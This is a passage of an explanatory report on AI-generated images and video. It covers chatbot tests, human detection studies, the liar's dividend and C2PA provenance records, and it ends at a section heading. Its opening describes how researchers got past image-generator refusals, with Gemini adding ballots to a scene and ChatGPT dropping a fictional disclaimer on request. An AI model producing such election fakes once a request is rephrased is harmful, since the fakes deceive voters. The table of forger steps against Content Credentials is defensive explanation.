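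Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, an image and video generator, made a requested scene of ballot tampering but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the mail with ballots when asked. The slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a notice that it was fictional, but the faster version removed the notice on request.

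Finally, the team showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most answered wrongly, even about images they had made. Norden called them "uniformly bad" at this and said they sometimes credited synthetic images to real photographers. The chatbots probably did better on the written claims because they could draw on years of rebuttals by election officials and journalists of the old stories about rigged machines. No such rebuttals exist yet for a newly generated picture.

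The October follow-up tests showed little improvement. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August, requires large AI companies to put a hidden record of AI origin in their images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots did not check for these records. The researchers also repeated their spring requests for fake election images on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, apparently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered election fraud prompts with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark to its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

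### Which tools can now check for a watermark

EBU Spotlight reviewed separate checking tools that several companies released during 2026. Google built SynthID checks into Chrome, its search engine and Gemini, which can now also read Content Credentials. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own output and opened a public page for checking it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu with His Arms Around Hakeem Jeffries* (2026) traced a fabricated political photograph to an OpenAI tool in November. But OpenAI's page accepted only still images and audio when EBU Spotlight reviewed it, so it could not have checked the videos in NewsGuard's test. Some journalists work around this by uploading screenshots from a video.

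Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also launched public checkers for material made with their own tools. Meta's relies on a watermark called Content Seal, and Reuters found in July that the checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the watermark. This is a serious weakness in practice because cropping is one of the most common changes people make to a picture before sharing it.

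Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined thirteen AI companies' detection tools in August and concluded that they needed improvement. Even if each tool worked perfectly on its own company's output, a viewer who did not know where a picture came from might have to try several of them.

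## Experiments on whether people can tell AI-generated images and video from real ones

Researchers test unaided detection by showing people a mix of real and AI-generated items and asking them to tell which are which without a search engine or detector. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues covered 56 such studies of images, video, audio and text. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of realistic AI-generated faces, and in several, untrained people scored close to chance. Most of this older work used StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020, so newer experiments are a better guide to current images and video.

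### Short video clips

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) recruited 87 people aged 18 to 70, none of whom worked professionally with AI, computer graphics or video. Each person watched the same 36 silent clips, 18 real and 18 AI-generated, and could replay them before answering. Some of the AI clips were generated from a written description (text-to-video), some were animated from a still image (image-to-video), and some were real footage that software had extended beyond the edges of the frame ("outpainted").

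Participants were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the animated stills, 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the text-to-video clips as fake. They correctly accepted 64% of the real footage and called the other 36% fake. Someone guessing at random would call real and synthetic clips fake equally often, so the detection rates need to be compared with that 36% rather than with 50%. Participants called text-to-video clips fake slightly more often than real ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, though not much.

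Viewers had particular trouble with landscapes, mistaking real footage of natural scenery for AI about half the time. Sarfraz and colleagues infer that viewers generally tend to assume clips are synthetic, but their averages don't support this for the whole set, since viewers called about 47% of the clips AI-generated and 50% actually were. The results for particular subjects are also uncertain, because the study had only two AI clips for each combination of technique and subject.

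A much larger experiment gave similar results. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Participants watched silent clips of everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, along with real footage matched by topic. They correctly classified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, so they mistook almost 37% of the real clips for AI, close to the rate in the smaller study.

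Before the test, participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which was very close to their actual average. But individuals had little idea of how good they were. The weakest quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants who were overconfident about individual clips were also more willing to share the ones they thought were real. This is a correlation, and Xue and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence causes sharing.

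*DF26* (2026) reports the worst result for viewers. Its participants called clips from one generator, LTX 2.3, fake 25.2% of the time and genuine clips fake 24.0% of the time, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. The generator had an advantage because it built each clip from the first frame of a real video. But an earlier LTX model also started from a picture, and viewers in the 2025 study recognised its animated stills 79% of the time. Better software may not account for the whole drop, because the two experiments used different footage and different people.

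### Photographs

Results for still images vary much more, from 54% to 85% correct, probably in large part because researchers choose the pictures differently. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, designed a hard test. He took captions from real photographs of men and women, ran each one several times through the image generator Midjourney, and kept the most realistic results. In his online quiz, 165 users correctly identified 52% of the AI images and 56% of the real ones, or 54% overall. They had mostly heard of the quiz through personal and professional networks, and he suspects they knew more about AI than the general public.

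Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found a much higher average accuracy, 85%, among 1,664 people aged 20 to 69. They used ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to recreate real portraits, and do not mention selecting the most convincing versions. About two-thirds of participants said they used a painting-like appearance as a clue, which suggests that many of the fakes had a visible style.

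Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade among people using phones and about two points among people using computers. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points below men. Computer users scored almost four points higher overall, but participants chose their own device and few of the older ones used a computer. An older person who switched from a phone to a computer might therefore gain less than these figures suggest.

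Confident participants also scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.4 among phone users. Kim and Kim asked about confidence after the test, so the answers may partly reflect how well people felt it had gone. Confidence in a single answer does seem to predict whether it is correct. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found that accuracy rose from about 30% when people rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7.

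One experiment used the kinds of pictures people send to insurers, shops and courts, such as photos of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six generators each made one version of each of 200 real photographs, and nobody selected the best outputs. The 136 participants recognised 65% of the synthetic pictures and mistook 36% of the real ones for synthetic. They rejected just over half of the real receipts, which would be a serious problem for an honest customer seeking a refund.

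Detection depended heavily on the generator. People recognised 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The same people called 36% of real photographs synthetic, so they could still tell Google's pictures from real ones to a small degree, although Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% figure as indistinguishable from chance.

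It is unclear whether looking for longer helps. In the quiz by Pavão, slower answers were more accurate. In the test of legal evidence, accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest. Even the fast answers in that test typically took 12 seconds, longer than the average answer in the quiz. A few extra seconds may help someone notice a flaw, while a two-minute answer probably means the picture is hard to judge. Assigning viewing times at random would test this, but neither experiment did so.

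Fakes from newer generators are sometimes easier to spot than older ones, although viewers' accuracy is close to chance for the strongest recent generators. Before any training, participants in a study by Guo and colleagues correctly classified about 57% of single faces when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 and about 78% when they came from OpenAI's GPT-5 interface, which is five years newer. The newer faces often looked too perfect. The StyleGAN2 faces did not, and their errors tended to be small and local, which untrained people find harder to notice.

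### Why most flagged clips would be real

In most of these experiments, half the items were fake. If someone instead scrolled through 1,000 clips, 100 of them text-to-video and 900 real, and made errors at the same rates as viewers in the 2025 video study, they would flag 43 of the fakes and 324 (36%) of the real clips as fake. Only about 12% of the 367 flagged clips would be fake.

A clip picked at random has a 10% chance of being fake. If a viewer suspects it is fake, that chance rises to only 12%, because viewers are nearly as likely to suspect a real clip as a text-to-video one. The suspicion multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 43/36, or about 1.2, giving 1.2 to 9. Judging a clip real is just as uninformative, since 9% of the clips judged real are still fake.

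The multiplier does not depend on the share of clips that are fake, but the chance that a flagged clip is fake does. If 1% of all clips were fake, about 1.2% of flagged clips would be fake. That figure would rise to 54% if half of all clips were fake, and to 91% if 90% were. A viewer whose feed was full of synthetic clips would usually be right to call one fake, but almost entirely because fakes were so common in the feed.

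The table shows the same calculation for the average results of five experiments, assuming that 10% of items are fake. The two rates for the portrait study follow from its published averages.

| Experiment | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged items that would be fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Hand-picked images of people | 52% | 44% | 12% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video, all three techniques | 57% | 36% | 15% |
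| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video | 61.5% | 36.5% | 16% |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs used as evidence | 65% | 36% | 17% |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 40% |

When fakes are rare, even the portrait participants, who were right 85% of the time, would be wrong about most of the pictures they flagged. The false alarm rate then matters more than the hit rate because it applies to many more items. If 10% of items are fake, the hit rate must be more than nine times the false alarm rate for most flagged items to be fake.

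Detection software has the same difficulty. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were synthetic, nearly 90% of alerts from one combination of detectors would be false, compared with 43% from a single detector with a much lower false alarm rate.

### How far a laboratory resembles a feed

The 12% figure applies to a viewer who judges every clip as suspiciously as a participant in an experiment. People scrolling for entertainment rarely do this. They may flag far fewer clips, and only those that look badly wrong. Their flags could then be more reliable, but they would also miss more fakes. None of these experiments measured how often people become suspicious without a prompt.

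Telling people to expect fakes seems to change their answers. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes an online test in which participants at first called a disproportionate 63% of the images fake, then became less suspicious after only a few images. Of the 15,205 participants who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right.

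Viewers who are not looking for fakes may notice little that suggests a video is AI-generated. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people who watched real and AI videos, either normally or while trying to detect fakes. Their gaze patterns did not differ between real and AI videos, so there is no sign that flaws in the AI videos drew their eyes.

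Laboratory clips also lack captions, known sources and replies. Some of this context would help viewers, since an implausible story or an anonymous account is a good reason to doubt a picture. A viewer who sees a sensational clip from an unknown account during a war should start by assuming that the chance it is fake is higher than 10%. But a caption can also make a fake more convincing, and other users may confidently vouch for it. The two video studies also removed the sound, another possible source of clues.

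The hardest difference to judge is how the fakes were selected. Several of the experiments used only the most realistic outputs, and Pavão defends this by arguing that people who post fakes also choose their best attempts. Some surely do, but feeds also contain many careless fakes that would be too easy for a difficult test. A person's hit rate on all the synthetic material they see is therefore probably higher than 43%. But even if the viewer in the example caught every fake, a false alarm rate of 36% would still leave about three-quarters of the flagged clips real.

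Poor picture quality is likely to make it even harder to tell real images from fakes outside the laboratory. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that accuracy dropped significantly once images had been sent over the internet or re-digitised. Compression removes fine detail, including some of the flaws that might expose a fake. The most common version of the Maduro picture, which looked like a photograph of a television screen, would have had the same problem.

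### Judging together on Reddit

The Reddit group r/RealOrAI comes closer to everyday conditions. Its members post pictures, videos and sound recordings and argue about whether AI made them. Some posters who already know the answer test the others by sending it privately to a bot, which waits 12 hours, summarises the group's opinion and then reveals the answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the group's opinion with the poster's answer for 285 such posts.

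The group was right 72% of the time. It caught 95 of the 119 AI posts (80%) but wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real posts (33%). It was much better than the viewers in the video studies at catching fakes, but hardly better at accepting real material. At the group's rates, if 10% of posts were fake, only about a fifth of the posts it flagged would be fake.

These posts differed from the laboratory clips, so the 72% can't be compared directly with the 60%. It is fairer to compare the group with its own members. Individual members who explained their reasoning were right 66% of the time, against 72% for the group as a whole on a similar set of posts. When at least four people gave a reasoned verdict, the majority was right 85% of the time. But that figure covers only 27 posts, and when three people gave one, the majority was right less than half the time, so the benefit of having more people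 judge a post is promising but uncertain.

Discussion may help by bringing out better evidence, since one person who finds the original can settle the question for the whole group. About 70% of the comments that gave a reason mentioned something visible, such as a strange hand or a blurred background, while 4% came from people who had looked for the source. The bot's summaries mentioned the source about four times as often as individual comments did.

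Like fact-checkers, the group is slow. An opinion that takes 12 hours to form would have come too late for many of the people who saw the fake pictures of Maduro's capture. The posts also depend on the honesty and knowledge of the people who submit them, and only about a third of the posts with a supposedly known answer had enough information for the comparison. Over the year, members became more likely to call real posts AI, but they also caught more fakes, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

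### What training achieves

Practice without instruction helps very little. Users who repeated Pavão's quiz improved only slightly, and participants in the legal evidence study were no better after 20 pictures than at the start. A short round of feedback may not be enough either. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found no improvement after ten practice images with answers, or after a lesson on how image generators work. Clear visual examples of flaws helped more.

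Guo and colleagues gave 524 people such examples in short videos and practice questions. Some participants learned about flaws common to five generators, and others only about the generator that made their test images. The figures below show the share of single faces that each group classified correctly before and after training.

| Source of the fake faces | General training | Training on that generator |
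|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% to 67.6% | 58.0% to 68.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% to 81.2% | 89.4% to 97.4% |
| GPT-5 interface | 75.1% to 75.7% | 82.0% to 93.9% |

Training on the right generator worked well, but people who see a picture online seldom know which generator might have made it. General training is more realistic, but its results were much weaker for the two newer systems, and it led people to reject more real faces in three of the five generator groups. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe the same side effect in earlier training by Chen and colleagues, which improved recognition of AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points but reduced accuracy on real faces by five.

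Their own experiment avoided this problem. In 2024, 32 American intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson from an expert, and judged 40 more. The order of the two sets varied among analysts, so an easier second set could not explain the result. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points from 72%, and accuracy on real images rose by 14 points. If viewers in the example feed cut their false alarm rate by the same 14 points, they would wrongly flag 198 real clips instead of 324. The estimate for real images is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under one point to almost 28. Analysts who check information for a living may also learn more from such a lesson than most people would.

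The benefits of training can last for months if the fakes come from the same generators. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months and found that their accuracy had not fallen significantly. They did about as well on new pictures from the same generators. Nobody tested whether the lessons helped with a generator released in the meantime, and a lesson about mismatched earrings no longer helps once generators draw earrings correctly. For clips like the hardest ones in *DF26*, there may be no visible flaw that people could be taught to spot.

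Chatbots are not yet a general substitute for people trained to spot fakes. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Tan and colleagues report the result stated in the title, but the four models they tested missed most fakes from the generators whose images were harder to detect.

Lessons in checking sources should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on how a picture looks, but their record with false news is mixed. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true stories from false ones by 26.5%, but the effect did not last. They also cite research in which people who searched online to check a false story sometimes ended up believing it more. Lessons therefore have to teach people how to judge what they find, as well as to search.

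## Whether fakes make people doubt genuine pictures

In several of the detection experiments, viewers who were looking for fakes called more than a third of genuine clips and photographs fake. Outside the laboratory, people could come to doubt a genuine recording because someone caught on camera dismisses it as AI-generated, or they could start to distrust pictures in general after seeing and hearing a lot about fakes.

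### What people tell pollsters

In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of 5,023 US adults published in September 2025, 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell whether something was made by AI or by a person. 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell.

A poll two months later seems to contradict this. According to Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, 71% of 1,000 adults had at least some confidence that they could recognise such videos. But that includes 26% who chose "somewhat confident", the middle of five options, so only 45% chose one of the two more confident answers. Verasight asked only about video, while Pew's question covered anything AI might have made.

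In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 85% of 1,591 American adults, including more than eight in ten in each party, thought AI-generated political content was likely or very likely to spread misleading information about the midterms. But when Marist asked for the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, 26% chose misleading information, down from 35% in January 2020, and 33% chose voter fraud. The drop doesn't prove that people worry less about misleading information, because each person could choose only one threat and more people now chose fraud or voter suppression.

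These questions measure what people expect and how they rate themselves. The 85% had good reason for their prediction, since campaigns went on to run ads in which synthetic versions of their opponents gave invented speeches. But one voter who expects misleading ads may believe none of them, while another may become so wary that they reject a genuine recording too. Both could give a pollster the same answer, so widespread worry is not evidence of harm.

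Questions that pollsters repeat over several years are more useful. In September, AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported that 37% of Americans found it easy to know whether information was true. That figure had changed little since 2024, although image and video generators had improved greatly. If fakes were making people much less sure of what is true, it should probably have fallen. It is only a rough measure, though, because the question covers all information, not just pictures. Although the figure was stable, Lauren Woodman, president of USAFacts, AP-NORC's partner in the poll, described trust in information as "low and declining".

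### Genuine footage blamed on AI

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend in 2019. An Associated Press article in the Sentinel Colorado quotes their warning that a sceptical public would be "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence". They expected those with the most prominent opinions to gain power, because the public would no longer be able to settle an argument by looking at the evidence.

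In September 2025 a video showed a small black bag and a long white object falling from an upstairs window of the White House. The press office told news outlets that a contractor had been doing maintenance, which seemed to confirm that the video was real. Hours later, according to Newsday (2025), President Trump said it had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed. He also told reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Hany Farid, a forensics expert, examined the video and found that the shadows were consistent and the flags moved naturally.

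A case in Nigeria had higher stakes than the White House video because it involved a politician's reputation. In early 2026 a TikTok video appeared to show the senator Adams Oshiomole massaging a woman's feet in a private jet, and his media aide said in a statement that it was AI-generated. *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026), by the Nigerian fact-checkers DUBAWA, describes how they inspected the lighting and fingers, tried three detection tools and wrote to the woman who had posted the video. One tool found almost no sign of manipulation, one was inconclusive and one could not analyse the file. The woman did not reply, though other media reported that she had said on Instagram that the video was not AI. DUBAWA rated the senator's claim false but concluded only that the video was "likely real". The denial had taken one press statement, and some of the senator's supporters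 on Facebook were already blaming the opposition for the video.

Dismissing a genuine recording as fake does not always work. In Sudan, a public figure named Ardol said that opponents had used AI to fabricate a recording, which investigators found to be authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most people rejected this claim, pointing to insider jokes and local jargon that they thought no AI system of the time could have produced. Their argument was sensible, but it gets weaker as the systems improve.

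### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Cases like these show that politicians try the excuse, but measuring what they gain from it requires an experiment. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that politicians can win support by calling real scandals fake. It draws on five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022.

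Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement claiming that the story was fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other accused the politician's opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

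Across four experiments, both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician after a written report, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 58th place, counting from the least supportive. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial.

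Video was much harder to deny. In February 2021, neither version of the claim significantly raised support for the politician among people who had watched the footage. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the appeal to uncertainty failed again, but the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, which may have made the excuse more believable. But the second experiment also took place just after that year's midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong, so the reason for the change is unclear.

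It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fakes. One experiment, which used only written reports, compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention fake news. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but did not clearly beat the plain denial. The gain may therefore come mostly from false denials, which politicians could make long before deepfakes, although plain denials might themselves work better now that people know about fakes.

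A later German experiment found a large advantage for politicians who called a genuine video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the American videos had been too well known, since participants found about half of them somewhat familiar. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians with slurred speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

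| Average rating out of 7 | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Viewers rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher after the lie than after the apology. But the experiment didn't include a group in which the politician stayed silent, so it can't show whether the lie improved the politician's standing or the apology damaged it. An apology confirms the offence, and viewers may think less of a politician who admits to having been drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that greater suspicion of the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.2 points, which would mean that most of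 the difference had some other cause.

People who had seen the first politician apologise still gave the video an average of 4.09 on the manipulation scale, where 4 meant undecided. They doubted a genuine video even though its subject had accepted it. Reading a definition of deepfakes just before answering may have made them suspect manipulation.

A false accusation can also come from someone other than the person in the video. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed participants an authentic political speech about the European Green Deal and an invented fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both accusations made the speech less credible, and the effect lasted three days, but neither accusation changed participants' views on the policy. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy.

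Party loyalty affects who accepts the excuse. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician was from their own party. The excuse may therefore be enough for a politician who only needs to keep existing supporters. In the American experiments, however, false claims about written reports also won over some supporters of the other party.

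### Doubt that spreads to other pictures

On 12 March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the start of the war with Iran. X users claimed that a screenshot showed six fingers on one of his hands and that an AI double had replaced him because he was dead or wounded. One post making the claim had nearly five million views. PolitiFact checked the footage and found five fingers on each hand throughout. Chopra (2026) writes in *What's real anymore?* that the apparent extra finger was part of his palm in an odd light.

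Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop and held up both hands. Sceptics asked why his cup was still full after a large sip, and cited a detector that had scored the clip "96.9 percent AI-generated", although other detectors disagreed. After a third video, with the American ambassador, some people examined the shape of his ears. Netanyahu wanted people to believe the footage, so this was not a liar's dividend. The suspicion had some basis, since his official account had posted a video with an AI-generated Farsi voice in the first days of the war.

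The case shows how far doubt can go, but one viral rumour can't show whether people in general have become more doubtful. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, an early attempt to test this, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) found that a political deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and that the more uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. The second finding is weaker because the researchers controlled which video people saw but not how uncertain they felt, and people who already distrust the news may be quicker to feel uncertain about a video.

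In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants AI-generated videos and the rest human-made ones, then showed everyone human-made videos. Those who saw AI videos first doubted the later ones more and were less confident in their judgements, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated. This is good reason to take the effect seriously, but a study of this size can reliably detect only fairly large differences, and it can't show whether the doubt lasts after the experiment.

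Warnings can also make people doubt accurate content. Hameleers and Marquart cite work by Freeze and colleagues in which a misinformation warning lowered the credibility of a news article whether or not the warning was correct. Labels have less consistent effects. In the British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels did not raise general concern about misinformation. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labelled AI images became more willing to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images.

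Whether extra doubt is harmful depends on what people doubt. Suppose a viewer believes 70% of genuine pictures and 40% of fakes. After reading about deepfakes, the viewer might get better at telling them apart, which is useful caution, or might believe both less often. The last two columns of the table show what the viewer would believe in a feed of 950 genuine pictures and 50 fakes.

| | Genuine pictures believed | Fakes believed | Genuine pictures believed in the feed | Fakes believed in the feed |
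|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 665 | 20 |
| Useful caution | 70% | 20% | 665 | 10 |
| Blanket disbelief | 50% | 20% | 475 | 10 |

Both changes keep the viewer from believing ten fakes, but blanket disbelief also makes the viewer reject 190 genuine pictures, or 19 for every fake avoided. Wolf and colleagues showed participants only genuine videos at the end, so they can show that people doubted these more, but not whether people would also have caught more fakes.

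Thomas Nowotny, who leads an AI research group at the University of Sussex, told Chopra that people should treat photos, video and audio "on the same footing as hearsay". Hannah Covington of the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, warned against letting AI destroy people's willingness to trust anything. The two views are compatible, because sensible people accept some hearsay after asking who is repeating it and how they know. But this takes much more effort than disbelieving everything. Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026).

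The closest thing to a record of changing habits is Elmas's study of a Reddit group whose members grew more suspicious of both real and fake posts. That looks more like blanket disbelief than useful caution, but people who join a group to look for fakes are hardly typical.

Some people may stop caring whether a picture is genuine. After the strike on the school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack, which AFP found was very likely AI-generated. "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real," one Reddit user wrote. Children did die in the strike, so this user was not misled about the main fact. But someone who accepts an invented picture because it fits a true story may later accept one that supports a false claim.

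### Whether the fears are overstated

Sceptics point out that harmful fakes are a tiny part of what people see. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, but most of these were harmless or non-political, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* found deepfakes about as believable as false claims in text or audio, so a fake video may have no special power to deceive.

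The experiments also support the sceptics, because a false claim of fakery did not significantly lower general trust in the media compared with silence in the American studies or an apology in the German one. Trust may have had little room to fall in the American studies, where only 23% to 33% of people who saw no false claim said they trusted the media. That explanation works less well for the German participants, whose average trust was about 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 and could easily have fallen. A single false claim seems to damage belief in one recording without damaging trust in the media generally, but nobody in these experiments heard such claims week after week, as a regular user of X might.

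One reply is that the Canadian figures cover a single election in 2025, and the Middle East war in 2026 was very different. Chopra reports an estimate from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, that one network of X accounts posting AI content about the war had gained more than a billion views. An AI video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views before X attached a user-written correction. A fake can also matter a great deal for a few hours without showing up in averages over a whole election.

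A low count of fakes is weak evidence that people still trust genuine pictures. If harmful fakes are rare, most people hear about them far more often than they see them, and the warnings may do more than the fakes to make people suspicious. Counts of deepfakes also leave out genuine footage that people wrongly reject, such as Netanyahu's press briefing.

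## Content Credentials: a signed record of where a file came from

The fact-checkers who examined the Nigerian senator's video could conclude only that it was "likely real". If the video had carried a Content Credential, the signed provenance record that C2PA defines, they could have checked that too.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 and released the first version of its standard in January 2022, according to C2PA's news archive. They drew on two older projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. Version 2.3 of the specification, published in January 2026, sets out how the records work (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.4 came out in April.

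### One news photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first computes a hash of the image, which is a short code of fixed length calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, one of the three methods that C2PA allows, always produces 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a feature film. A tiny change to the input produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify one exact file.

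The camera then writes a series of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. They can include the camera model, the time, the GPS location, a thumbnail and the hash of the image. The camera lists the assertions, with a hash of each one, in another document called the claim, and signs it. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the manifest, which the camera stores inside the image file. The hash of the image has to leave out the bytes that hold the manifest, because adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash.

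The camera signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. The signature comes with a certificate, in which an issuing body states that the public key belongs to a particular signer. Websites prove their identity to browsers in much the same way. A separate time-stamping service can confirm when the camera signed the claim, so that people can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

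At the newspaper, an editor crops a parked car out of the picture. This changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. When the editor exports the picture, the editing program computes a new hash, adds a statement recording the crop, lists the camera's manifest as the parent, and signs the new manifest with its own certificate. The file now contains two manifests. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends making a new manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, so ten minutes of small adjustments would add one manifest instead of dozens.

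A reader's software starts with the newer manifest. It checks the signature, compares each statement with its hash in the claim, and recomputes the hash of the picture. It also checks whether the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's trust list, which names bodies that issue certificates to the makers of cameras and software. A record can pass all the other checks even if none of these bodies has approved its signer.

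The software then follows the reference back to the camera's manifest. It can confirm that nobody has altered this manifest, but it can't recompute the camera's hash, because the uncropped picture is no longer there. The reader has to rely on the editing program's record of what happened between the two manifests, and on the camera's thumbnail, if there is one.

### What fails if one pixel changes

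If somebody darkens a single pixel in the published picture and leaves the record alone, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the software reports that the file has changed. The forger can try to repair the record, but each repair causes another check to fail.

| What the forger does | What the reader's software finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a pixel | The picture does not match its hash |
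| Also writes the new hash into the manifest | That statement does not match its hash in the claim |
| Also corrects the claim | The signature does not fit the claim |
| Also signs the new claim with a homemade certificate | The signature fits, but no issuer on the trust list stands behind it |
| Deletes the whole record | There is nothing to check |

The last option is the easiest, and it works on any picture. The check also fails after harmless changes. If a website shrinks the photograph so that it loads faster, the hash no longer matches, and nobody can tell from the mismatch whether the photograph was resized or forged.

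### A picture from an AI generator

An AI-generated picture of a flooded street goes through the same steps, but on the AI company's servers instead of in a camera. The servers compute the hash, write a manifest recording which generator was used and that AI created the image, and sign it with the company's certificate. If a designer later pastes a real photograph of a boat into the scene, the editing program can list both pictures as ingredients of the new one.

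A manifest can be more informative than a watermark. For example, one could have listed the privacy edit that left an AI watermark in the photograph of Ro Khanna and his father.

The record's weakness is that it depends on the cooperation of everyone who handles the picture. Taking a screenshot removes the manifest, and is even easier than cropping out a visible watermark, as Ian Weber did with his Maduro picture. Someone who runs a generator on their own computer may never create a manifest.

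### What a valid record proves

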